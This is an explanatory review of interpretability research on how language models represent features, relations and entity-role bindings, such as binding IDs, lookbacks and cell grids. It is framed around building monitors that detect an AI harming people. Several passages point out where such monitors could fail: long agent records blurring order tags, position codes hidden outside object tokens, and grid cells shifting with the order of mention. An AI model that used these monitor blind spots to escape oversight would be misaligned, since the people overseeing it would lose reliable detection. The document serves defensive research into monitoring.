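The best-known counterexamples to the strong form are days and months. On a straight line, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends, although Monday follows Sunday. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call such a feature *irreducible* if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. A feature combining latitude and longitude is reducible because the two are roughly independent, and a feature for dog breeds is reducible because each breed can have its own direction. They found circles for days, months and years in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B, by grouping SAE dictionary entries that point in similar directions.

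If we number the days from 0 to 6, day d is at

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

and moving two days forward means turning by about 103 degrees. Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by giving them 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers then replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it got only 8 of the 49 right, so having the circle is clearly not enough to do the arithmetic.

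A circle is non-linear only in a limited sense, because it lies in a plane and a linear probe with two outputs can read the cosine and sine. Engels and colleagues note in a footnote that the features occupy a linear subspace of more than one dimension. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent numbers in two-digit addition as helices, which combine a circle with a straight line. Helices also lie in such a subspace.

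Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a more serious exception in recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a single running state. These networks encoded token position in concentric layers, like an onion. A linear probe could not read a feature that depended only on distance from the centre, because every layer has the same average. Transformers, by contrast, have less need to pack a whole sequence into one vector.

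It is also unclear whether positions between the days on the circle represent anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday, which suggests a continuous representation of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, but doubt this interpretation. The shifts were at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused similarly small shifts. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", pushing the activation along the circle, halfway to the next day, changed the predicted time by about a minute, while a push of the same size off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

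Uncertainty between two days doesn't produce activations between them on the circle either. For "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved from one of the days towards the centre of the circle rather than round it towards the other day. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a ring. They note that weekdays are discrete, so continuous concepts such as colour may behave differently.

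Separate one-dimensional features can form a ring when a network has to compress them, as Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each passage of Wikipedia text, then trained a small network to compress that record into fewer numbers and reconstruct it. Every word was an on/off feature by construction, yet the months formed a circle. Overlapping directions help the network reconstruct words that tend to occur together, as "December" and "Christmas" do. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, so neighbouring months get overlapping directions. A linear decoder still recovered the individual months, explaining 98% of their variance. In networks that compressed the record less, the months' directions moved towards right angles and the circle disappeared.

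Prieto and colleagues distinguish these *presence-coding* features, which record whether something is there, from *value-coding* features, which record a quantity. A network trained on clock-style addition computes with sines and cosines, so it also develops a circle even though its inputs are uncorrelated. The network had 94% accuracy with only the directions for those sines and cosines, and 3% with those directions removed.

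It isn't settled whether large language models compute with their circle for the days of the week or whether the circle is only a by-product of word statistics. It may have begun as a by-product and then become useful for arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues cite work showing that a model can have a circle for a cyclic concept and not compute with it. If the model does compute with the angle, I think the circles refute the claim that every feature is a single line, but not the looser claim that features occupy small linear subspaces. The looser claim is enough for most linear tools, as long as researchers look for more than one direction at a time.

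### Storing a feature linearly and reading it linearly

Adding up directions is a claim about how a model stores features. Whether a linear probe can read them back is a separate matter, and Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that it is much more demanding. Suppose a model has m possible features, of which at most k are active at once, and stores them as a sum of directions. If any method of reading is allowed, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly as

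k · log(m/k)

If every feature must be readable by a linear probe, whichever k features are active, it grows roughly as

k² · log m

up to a factor of about log k. Ten times as many active features then need nearly a hundred times as many dimensions, instead of about ten times. Adding a threshold to the probe, as in the example with three directions 120 degrees apart, doesn't improve this much. In both cases the number of possible features can still be exponential in the number of dimensions, so superposition survives. The limit is on how many can be active together.

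The proof also shows why a feature can be stored along one direction and read with another. A probe for "cat" has to be nearly at right angles to the stored directions of all other features, but those stored directions can overlap heavily with one another. The unbinding vector (1, −0.75) in the previous section likewise read out the agent exactly, even though the agent and patient roles overlapped.

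The number of dimensions required is quadratic because the probes must work for every combination of features. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that if the stored directions are random, about k · log m dimensions are enough to read one given combination accurately with high probability. So in a model with an intermediate number of dimensions, probes could read nearly all combinations accurately and still fail on a few. Good average accuracy gives little information about unusual combinations, such as Vompa's example, "Christmas in July".

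### Relations as maps between entities

So far the features have been properties of one thing. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether relations between two things are linear as well. In "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", the subject is Miles Davis and the object is the trumpet. Their hypothesis is that one fixed matrix and one fixed vector turn the activation for any musician into the activation from which the model predicts that musician's instrument:

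o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the activation at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and o is the final activation before the model names the object. A matrix multiplication plus a constant is called an *affine* map. The researchers estimated W by averaging the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in s change o, over eight examples. They calculated the constant b from the same examples. The number β corrects for this method's tendency to underestimate the size of the changes.

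The test covered 47 relations, using only facts that the model already got right. In 48% of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the full GPT-J model for most subjects. Adding a constant vector to s, as in the king-and-queen arithmetic, did considerably worse. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. Results were worst for relations whose answers are names of people or companies, perhaps because there are so many possible answers.

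Hernandez and colleagues also ran the map backwards. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they computed

Δs = W⁻¹(o_guitar − o_trumpet)

One experiment used an approximate inverse of the linear map to calculate what to add to the activation for Miles Davis so that the model would say he played the guitar. For several relations, this kind of edit worked about as well as replacing the whole activation, in this case with a guitarist's. In another test, GPT-J read prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo. Across thousands of facts, the model gave the true answer only 2% of the time, while the map, applied to the activation at the subject, gave it 54% of the time. The maps can therefore recover knowledge that doesn't reach the output.

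Relations tend to fit better when their subjects and objects occur together often in the training text. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.82 across relations between how often these pairs occurred together and the success of edits like the one to Miles Davis. Success was consistently above 90% once the average pair had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo 1B. These thresholds held regardless of when in training a relation reached them.

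OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, even though stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average. Edits succeeded only 44% of the time, so the model must have some way of recalling these facts other than a linear map. The correlation between frequency and linearity also does not prove that frequency causes linearity. If it does, and if the same holds for events, then harm done by an AI system to a person is a poor candidate for a linear map, because ordinary text rarely describes it. This conclusion extrapolates to events from pairs such as France and Paris.

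Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, offer a different explanation, which may be compatible with the first. On OLMo 3 7B, the affine map matched the model 87.5% of the time for countries and their capitals, and 7.5% for people and their fathers. The researchers put each subject into the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and used a linear approximation to find which words its activation makes likely. They then checked how highly the model's own answer for a relation, right or wrong, ranked among those words. This ranking, which uses no information about the relation, correlated at 0.74 with how well the affine map fitted, over 28 relations. So a relation seems to be linear largely when its answer is already prominent in the model's representation of the subject. Names and genders are an exception, because a name isn't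 typically known for its gender, but the map has only two answers to choose from.

The maps may not be specific to one relation. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each map to the subjects of every other relation. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a degree or a character trait partly worked on one another's subjects, as did the maps from capital cities to countries and from foods to countries. The researchers conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "country of X", rather than encode distinct relations.

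*Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara, 2026) found near-perfect linearity for grammatical relations between forms of a word, in GloVe and two transformer models. Errors were much higher for encyclopedic facts, especially where one subject has several correct objects. Harming can also have several correct objects, since one agent can harm many people.

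### A straight line is not a binding

Whether a model represents a feature as a straight line is independent of whether it binds that feature to something, though people often treat evidence for linear features as evidence about composition. For example, in "The meeting is on Monday and the flight is on Thursday", let A and B be fixed matrices that mark the day of the meeting and the day of the flight, as in matrix binding, and let c(Monday) be Monday's point on a circle.

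| | Days bound to events | Days not bound |
|---|---|---|
| Each day is a direction | A·Monday + B·Thursday | Monday + Thursday |
| Days are points on a circle | A·c(Monday) + B·c(Thursday) | c(Monday) + c(Thursday) |

Swapping the two days changes both entries in the "bound" column and neither entry in the other column, whether or not the days lie on a circle. A model could mix up the meeting and the flight, or keep them apart, whether it represents every concept as a line or as a circle.

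Binding is also compatible with linearity. In the top left entry, "the meeting is on Monday" is a direction, A·Monday, which a linear probe could read. Tensor products also extend the linear representation hypothesis to bound structures. Finding separate linear directions for harm, humans and the model therefore doesn't show which column the model is in.

The affine maps don't settle this question either, although they concern relations. A model can retrieve "Paris" from what it learned about France in training because France has the same capital in every text. But whom a nurse harmed depends on the sentence. In "The nurse harmed the driver", a model that reads from left to right computes its activation at "nurse" before it reaches "driver", so no map applied to that activation can identify who was harmed. The model has to record the connection at a later token, or represent the two people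 separately until it needs the connection.

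## How do language models track which attribute belongs to which entity?

To study how models record connections that only the text in front of them can supply, researchers have mostly used simpler examples than "The nurse harmed the driver", such as

"Box A holds an apple, box B holds a banana. What is in box B?"

A plain sum of features would not preserve which fruit is in which box. Experiments since 2023 suggest that models instead do something like the following.

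1. At "A" and "apple", the model adds vectors that mark the first box and the first fruit. At "B" and "banana", it adds vectors that mark the second box and the second fruit. These vectors work as tags.
2. Attention copies each box's tag to the token of its fruit. The activation at "banana" now contains the fruit, the fruit's own tag and the tag of box B.
3. When the question mentions box B, the model copies the tag of box B to the last token, where it will compute the answer.
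4. Attention at the last token compares this tag with the box tags at "apple" and "banana". The one at "banana" matches, so attention copies the tag "second fruit" from there.
5. Attention then looks for the token with the tag "second fruit" and copies "banana" from it.

It took several rounds of correction to arrive at this picture, and it describes short texts better than long ones.

### Tags that researchers can swap

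Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, called the tags *binding IDs*. Their main test texts placed two people in the capitals of two countries, for example Alice in that of France and Bob in that of Thailand, and they asked LLaMA-30b which city each person lives in. Their hypothesis was that the model simply adds a tag to each country:

activation at "France" = France + first country tag

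activation at "Thailand" = Thailand + second country tag

The names have two tags of their own. If the hypothesis is right, we can average the activations at each country's position over many texts and subtract the first average from the second. The countries themselves cancel out, leaving the difference between their tags. Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should swap the tags, and the model should then answer that Alice lives in Bangkok.

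The table shows the share of answers that were correct according to the original text, adjusted for the model's general preference for some answers.

| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets of tags restored the original answers, which would be hard to explain if the edits had only damaged the activations. Adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

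Swapping the tags also affected further reasoning. In one test, LLaMA-65b had to work out a person's city from their country and then look up which colour the inhabitant of that city likes. Its accuracy fell from 73–79% to 24–28% when Feng and Steinhardt swapped one set of tags, and returned to 71–77% when they swapped both sets.

The tags are not simply token positions. In LLaMA, researchers can change an activation's apparent position in the text without changing the activation itself. Swapping the two names' apparent positions this way barely changed the answers.

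Tags from one kind of text often work in another, so they pass at least part of the test of reuse. When Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags in a task with three people and three countries, the model's accuracy fell to about 33%, the level of guessing. They then added tags computed from other tasks. Accuracy rose to 80% with tags from texts about people's favourite foods and to 71% with tags from texts about coloured shapes, but only to 47% with tags from short biographies. Tags from the original task gave 88%.

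The tags can also connect more than two things. In texts such as "Carol from Italy likes arts", swapping tags worked almost perfectly whether the question asked for the name, the country or the hobby.

Models don't always use tags. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions, a multiple-choice task in which letters stood for "Positive" and "Negative". Copying activations from the end of each option was nearly enough to change which letter the model chose, so those activations must have contained the letter and the option together. This is closer to the single bound unit that would be useful to a monitor, but it appeared only in this task.

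### The tags record order

Swapping tags shows that they matter but not what they encode. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, used texts with seven boxes and seven objects, and examined the activation at the box's letter in the question. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. In layer 8 of Llama 2 7B, the boxes' activations were arranged along one of these directions in the order the text had mentioned the boxes. They called this an *ordering ID*.

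Moving an activation along this direction changed the model's answer step by step. In one text, box Z held coffee, and the next objects were a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and some meat. When the model was asked about box Z, one step along the direction changed its answer to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". Further steps gave "map" again, then "string", "watch" and "meat". The repeated "map" and the missing "coat" suggest that each place in the order occupies a range along the direction, and that the steps did not always land in the next range.

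The direction does not encode token position. Filler words at the start of the text push every later token back, but the number of filler words had almost no correlation with the value along the direction.

In another control, which matters more for relations, Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that the objects were no longer in the boxes. For example, an apple was in one place and box E was somewhere else. The values for each object and the corresponding box were still strongly correlated, only slightly less than before. So the direction mainly encodes order, whether or not the text connects the object to the box.

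Matching tags are therefore poor evidence that a relation holds. If a text mentions the model first and then a human who got hurt, the two could have matching tags even if the model was uninvolved. The contrast set includes this case, and a detector has to get it right.

### Two lookups

Dai and colleagues examined only the question, so their results don't show how the tags get there from the text. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the whole route in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The model reads stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then answers a question about what one of them believes a container holds.

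Researchers found a pattern that they call a *lookback*. The model copies the same tag to two places. One copy, the *address*, goes next to information that may be useful later, and the other, the *pointer*, goes to the token where that information is needed. Attention matches the pointer to the address and copies the information stored there, the *payload*, to the pointer's token. This suits a model that reads from left to right, because it can label information before it reaches the question.

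To show that the model retrieves a tag before it retrieves the drink, Prakash and colleagues designed an experiment in which the tag and the drink would lead to different answers. Suppose the original story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the correct answer is coffee. A second story has new drinks and reverses the order of the characters and containers, so its correct answer is the first drink, tea. The researchers replaced the activation at the last token of the original story with the corresponding activation from the second story. The model would then answer "tea" if the activation contained the drink itself, but "beer", which is wrong for both stories, if it contained only the tag "first drink".

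In layers 34 to 52, the replacement made the model answer "beer". After layer 56, it made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases. Similar replacements at other tokens revealed the rest of the route.

| Layers | Token | What the activation contains |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | characters and containers in the story | their order tags |
| 33–38 | drinks in the story | the drink's own tag and those of its character and container |
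| 34–52 | last token | the tag of the correct drink |
| after 56 | last token | the drink itself |

In the second row, the activation at a drink already contains tags for the character, the container and the drink before the model reads the question, so a monitor might find the bound relation in one place. But the character's tag is just "first character", so the monitor would still have to look back in the text to find out who that is.

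Some of the stories also state that one character can see what the other does. "Bob can observe Carla's actions" gives the two people different roles, and reversing them changes who knows what. Prakash and colleagues compared runs in which a character could and could not see the other. Replacing activations in the sentence about visibility changed the answer only up to layer 23, and replacing those in the question changed it only after layer 31. Replacing both changed the answer from layer 10 on. This fits another lookback between layers 24 and 31, in which later tokens use a tag from the visibility sentence to retrieve information about the character who was seen. With only two characters, the researchers could not determine exactly what information is retrieved, but the results are consistent with an order tag for that character. So even when a relation has distinct roles, the model might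 answer using the observed character's position in the order ("second character") rather than their role ("the one observed").

Prakash and colleagues also ran these experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.

### Order tags blur in long lists

Language models can easily keep two or three groups in order. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used up to twenty groups in *Mixing Mechanisms* and found that order alone no longer explains the models' answers. They tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and two of those models on ten tasks.

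Their method also replaces the activation at the last token, but the texts separate three kinds of information. A short version looks like this.

| | Original text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

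Copying the activation from the other text into the original can have three effects.

- If it contains the position "second", the model will answer "jam". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the *positional* mechanism.
- If it contains "Ann", the model will look for Ann in the original text and answer "ale". This is the *lexical* mechanism.
- If it contains a pointer to "pie", the model will answer "pie". This is the *reflexive* mechanism.

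With twenty groups, Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. For the middle groups, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the right one, so the model still represented position approximately. The other two mechanisms give sharper signals, and which one dominates depends on the question.

A model needs the reflexive mechanism for questions such as "Who loves tea?" It reads "Tim" before "tea", so it cannot store "tea" in the activation at "Tim" for later matching. But the activation at "tea" can contain a pointer back to Tim, which the model can retrieve when the question mentions tea.

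It is hard to tell whether an activation holds a word or a pointer to that word, so the researchers copied an activation from a text in which the answer was "cod" into one that did not mention cod. The model did not answer "cod". One would expect this if the activation held a pointer, because the pointer would have nothing to point to. When they made the same replacement one layer later, the model did answer "cod", so it could give an answer that wasn't in the text.

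Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula for the score of group i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centred on p, and it is wider when p is in the middle of the list. Each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The researchers fitted the weights to the answers that Gemma 2 2B gave after interventions, and compared the predicted probabilities with the actual ones on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The formula scored 0.95 on average. A rule that puts all the probability on position p scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 scored by a rule that gives every group the same probability.

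Distance in the text matters too. Putting unrelated sentences between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism. With 10,000 tokens of padding, information about position almost disappeared for the first half of the groups, except the very first. An AI agent's record of its own actions can easily be that long, and a monitor that relied on order tags would be least reliable for events in the first half of the record.

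### From tags to a grid

In the examples so far, each person or box had one attribute, or one per question. Longer texts state several facts about each of several people, so a model has to record which relation an attribute belongs to and whom it describes. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studies short stories with three entities and four relations. One of the stories contains these facts.

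| | 1: was born in | 2: lives in | 3: loves | 4: dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Brad | Paris | Houston | London | Detroit |
| 2: Gary | Austin | Berlin | Chicago | Portland |
| 3: James | Hamilton | Split | Atlanta | Dallas |

Each city has a cell identified by two numbers, such as (2, 2) for Berlin. The researchers made 1,000 stories for each of five topics, using GPT-4o-mini to turn the facts into varied prose. They then collected Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations at the attributes (here, the cities) and used partial least squares regression to look for a small number of directions in the activations that vary together with the two numbers and can predict them.

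Two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit, and the results were best around layer 15 of 32. Plotting the activations along the first two directions gives a grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other. Activations in Qwen3-8B form a similar grid. The regression did not recover randomly assigned numbers.

A relation's number depends on when the story first introduces it, not just on its place among the facts about each person. Dai and colleagues reordered the facts about the second and third entities but not the first. If Gary's home now comes before his birthplace, "lives in" is still relation 2, because Brad's facts introduced it second. Directions fitted on either the original or the reordered stories predicted these numbers well in the other set, explaining about 80% of the variance. So the model seems to encode that a relation is the same one as earlier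 in the story, even when the wording differs.

To test whether the model uses the grid, the researchers asked it analogy questions such as "Sean is to Perm as Jose is to what?" In that story, Sean lives in Perm and Jose lives in Berlin, so the answer is Berlin. They moved the activation at "Berlin" towards each of 10,000 points on the grid and measured how strongly the model predicted "Berlin". The prediction was strongest when the activation was near the centre of Berlin's own cell and weakened as the activation moved away.

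They could also shift the numbers in the question instead of those in the answer. Shifting the relation number at "Perm" by one made the original answer less likely and the answer from the neighbouring cell more likely. In the story about Brad and Gary, this would shift the answer from Gary's birthplace, Austin, toward his home, Berlin. Shifting the entity number in the question moved the answer to another entity's attribute, and similar changes at the last token had similar effects.

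Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along the same number of random directions, as a control, hardly changed it. Disabling the small group of attention heads that contribute most to these answers, most of them in the middle layers, also sharply reduced accuracy.

This is good evidence that bindings can be read and, to a fair extent, controlled, at least in synthetic stories. When used to identify which of two people the word "female" referred to, the method was right 94% of the time in cases where the answer went against a stereotype. Earlier work had used the same setting to test probes that turn bindings into readable propositions. Real documents are harder, and in a set annotated for relation extraction, the fit was better for texts that resembled the training examples.

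### Order in images

Models that process images also have to record which colour belongs to which object and where each object is. A *vision encoder* turns small patches of the image into vectors, which a language model processes together with the words of the question. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked five such models questions about three objects in a row or column, such as which colour is to the left of the green square.

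At the last token, Qwen2-VL-7B first retrieves a square's position in the order and then its colour, as a language model does with text. Replacing the activation at that token with one from another image made the model choose the square at the other image's position when done in layers 20 to 22, and give the other image's colour when done after layer 22.

Most of the information about position comes from the vision encoder, which spreads it far beyond the objects. Linear probes that had learned to distinguish the left, middle and right squares also gave consistent outputs on the empty background, in strips running through each square's position. Swapping only the vectors for two squares between images did not reliably change the model's answer, but swapping the vectors for the strips did.

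When Cui and colleagues removed this information, accuracy dropped but stayed above chance, and the language model built its own order codes at the squares in layers 11 to 20. A monitor that checks only an object's tokens could therefore detect a code for the object's position but miss the one that usually determines the answer.

The researchers also tried to correct mistakes on ordinary photographs by adding the probes' directions to every image token. Accuracy rose from 53% to 72% for Gemma-3-4b and from 60% to 82% for Qwen2-VL-2B. The method corrected 40% and 54% of the models' mistakes, respectively, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. Since every token gets the same addition, the addition contains no information about which object is on the left. It presumably makes the model rely more on the position information it already has.

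Directions from horizontal arrangements corrected 33% of mistakes about vertical ones, almost as many as the 35% corrected by directions from vertical arrangements. This suggests a general code for order, although one might expect "left of" to have its own direction because, unlike most relations, it has position as part of its meaning.

### "Second relation" does not mean "harmed"

Models do bind attributes to entities, then, and researchers can edit those bindings. But what a tag such as "first entity, second relation" refers to depends on the text. Suppose a model reads that the assistant harmed the driver and thanked the nurse, and that the guard harmed the cook and thanked the chef. A text could report these facts in several orders. Under the numbering that Dai and colleagues used in 2026, the people would move between cells as follows.

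| Introduced first | Cell of the driver, whom the assistant harmed | Who is in cell (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| assistant, harming | (1, 1) | driver |
| assistant, thanking | (1, 2) | nurse |
| guard, harming | (2, 1) | cook |
| guard, thanking | (2, 2) | chef |

The facts are the same in every row. If a monitor learned from texts of the first kind that cell (1, 1) contains the assistant's victim, it would be wrong about all the other kinds. To use the grid correctly, it would first have to determine which numbers stand for the assistant and for harming in each text. A probe with a fixed direction cannot do this, but the model can because the words are still available at earlier tokens.

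Most of the experiments also don't test the hardest part of the problem, which is tracking which participant has which role. A box cannot be inside an apple, and a country does not live in a person, so once the model knows that two things belong together, their roles are obvious. But "the nurse harmed the driver" and "the driver harmed the nurse" have the same participants, so a tag that marks only which two belong together cannot distinguish them. Dai and colleagues did include one topic in which people fill every slot, with each main person's spouse, child, teacher and boss, and they found the grid there too. However, the stories introduce the main person first, so the pupil is mentioned before the teacher, and the result does not separate role from order of mention.

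Some evidence suggests that the cells encode more than order. In another test, Dai and colleagues grouped four relations by meaning. For example, the first two might be about jobs a person has and the last two about jobs the person hates. Attributes of similar relations had similar codes, and the boundary between the groups moved when the meanings changed. The researchers conclude that the cells also encode meaning. In the examples they give, however, a word such as "yet" or "but" appears exactly where the meaning changes, so the codes may partly reflect the contrast between clauses.

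Transfer between topics might seem to be better evidence for a direction with a fixed meaning. Directions fitted on one topic often predicted cells poorly in another. Dai and colleagues greatly improved the predictions by adding a translation vector to the activations, and concluded that the topics share a common structure. For a given cell, this vector is

Δ(cell) = average activation in topic 1 − average activation in topic 2

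This test is weaker because each cell gets its own vector. Adding Δ(cell) to a cell's activations from topic 2 shifts their average to exactly that cell's average in topic 1. This would work even if the activations from topic 2 contained no information about cells, because the vector would supply it. Choosing the vector also requires knowing the right cell. Dai and colleagues found that the vector alone sometimes predicted the cell better than the original activations did and sometimes worse, and they accept that it may contain information about the cell. Using a single vector for all twelve cells would be a much stronger test.

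Feng and Steinhardt's transfer experiment avoids this weakness because it tested whether the model could use tags from another task to answer questions. It supports the idea that models have a common code for "first" and "second", which is different from a common code for a relation. If the grids for two topics lined up, the second relation in a story about products, "designed in", would get the same code as the second relation in a story about people, "lives in". The better such codes transfer, the less a monitor can learn from them about which relation they stand for.

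The model could still have a direction for "victim" or "cause". The grid uses two to five directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the researchers found it by looking for numbers that record order. Finding a code for roles would require texts in which the same people change roles while their order stays the same.

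## Do models learn roles that any word can fill?

A model that can tell "the nurse harmed the driver" from "the driver harmed the nurse" may still lack a general agent role, because it could have a separate, unrelated feature for each word as agent. In *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles*, Lalisse and Smolensky (2021) require a code for word-role pairs to distinguish "cat as agent" from both "cat as patient" and "dog as agent". Separate features meet both requirements but fail the test of reuse, because a general role must accept new words.

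Researchers can leave a filler such as "welder" out of the data they use to fit a readout, but the model's training text may still include thousands of sentences in which a welder does something. To test whether the model can put a word into a role that the word never had in training, they have to control the training text.

### Grammar outweighs roles in sentence similarity

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with its passive, "The author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same agent and patient, and with "The author saved the lawyer", which reverses them. The models were GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B, Persimmon 8B and BERT, an older model in which every word can attend to both earlier and later words. For each sentence, the researchers took one activation that could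 contain information about the whole sentence, usually at the full stop. They then measured how closely the activations of two sentences pointed in the same direction (their cosine similarity).

In all four models, the original sentence was closer to the reversed sentence than to the passive. About 120 people who rated the similarity of such pairs judged the passive to be closer to the original.

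This shows that roles have less influence than grammar on the activation as a whole, but the roles could still be there. Suppose a model uses a tensor product in which all vectors have length one, the lawyer and the author are at right angles, and the agent and patient vectors have a cosine similarity of c. Leaving out the verb, the similarity between a sentence and its reversal is then also c. If c is 0.9, the two sentences look almost the same, yet unbinding still recovers the agent exactly. Something like this may happen in people. Lalisse and Smolensky reanalysed brain scans of 25 people reading sentences such as "The cat chased the dog", and concluded that the patterns for agents and patients overlap. (The effects in such scans are small, around 1 to 2%.)

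Denning and colleagues also looked for roles in smaller parts of the activations. They wrote sentences about giving in twelve grammatical structures, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They used the difference between two sentences' activations to train a linear classifier to predict whether the giver and the recipient were the same in both. They trained it on ten structures and tested it on the other two. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best layer, which was in GPT-2, it ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures they held out.

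However, judging pairs is harder for a linear rule than naming the giver. For example, the activation along some direction might be 1 if the man is the giver and −1 if the woman is. Subtracting one sentence's value from another's then gives 0 if the giver is the same, and 2 or −2 if the givers differ, depending on which sentence comes first. A linear rule can't put 0 on one side and both 2 and −2 on the other, so the classifier could fail even if this direction identified the giver perfectly.

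Attention gave clearer results. A classifier using the attention weights of a single head in BERT judged 79% of the pairs correctly, and its accuracy hardly depended on how different the two structures were. By comparison, about 70% of people rated pairs with matching roles as more similar than pairs with reversed ones. In most structures, the verb attended more to the giver than to the recipient, wherever they stood in the sentence. Denning and colleagues tested attention heads only in BERT, because their method requires words to be able to attend to later words. They did not test whether the head the classifier used affects what BERT predicts, and they studied only models trained to predict words, not models trained further to be assistants.

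### A formula for roles, fitted to real activations

Zhang and McCoy tested whether tensor products describe the activations of current models. For "the actor will see the chef", their encoder predicts the activation at the full stop as

W(actor ⊗ subject + see ⊗ verb + chef ⊗ object) + b

where W is a matrix that converts the table of products into a vector as long as the model's activation, and b covers what all the sentences share, such as the words "the" and "will". The researchers left the model unchanged and adjusted the word vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the predictions came as close as possible to the real activations. They fitted the encoder to about 24,000 such sentences and tested it on about 3,000 others.

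The table shows how much of the variation between activations the encoder explained. A score of 100% means perfect prediction, and 0% means the encoder did no better than always predicting the average. Embedding models are networks that summarise a text in one vector, for example for search.

| Model | Type | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | embedding | 94% |
| EmbeddingGemma | embedding | 92% |
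| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | embedding | 90% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | language | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | language | 71% |
| OLMo-2-13B | language | 64% |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that language models score lower because training doesn't push them to summarise the sentence at the full stop.

They then used the encoder for activation patching. After "the actor will see the student", the prompt continues "the student will be seen by the", and the model should answer "actor". Ordinary patching would use an activation from a second prompt, about a linguist, to make it answer "linguist". Zhang and McCoy instead used their formula to calculate how the activations of the two prompts should differ:

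W((linguist − actor) ⊗ subject)

They did this at every layer and token position in the three language models. The effects of the calculated edits correlated with those of ordinary patching at 0.9998 or higher. The match is this close even though the encoder leaves a quarter or more of the variance unexplained, presumably because most of what it misses is the same in both prompts and cancels out.

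Neither result is evidence of reuse, because unrelated features could produce both. There are only 159 pairs of a word and a role (77 subjects, 77 objects and 5 verbs), and the table of products in the encoders for language models has 1,024 entries, so W can map each pair to a vector unrelated to the others. The encoder would fit just as well if "actor as subject" and "actor as object" were as unrelated as Fodor and Pylyshyn feared.

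Zhang and McCoy did test reuse in a further experiment. They refitted the encoders without any sentence in which one of seven occupations, such as professor or musician, was the subject, or one of seven others, such as engineer or linguist, was the object. On the 5,145 sentences that contain these word-role pairs, the encoders' predictions explained 95% of the variance in activations on average, compared with 97% for new sentences made of familiar pairs. Part of that score comes from the other words in the sentence, which were in familiar roles. But if the three words contributed equally, a useless vector for the subject would lower the score to about 67%. So the vector for "professor as subject" must be largely predictable from professors as objects and other people as subjects.

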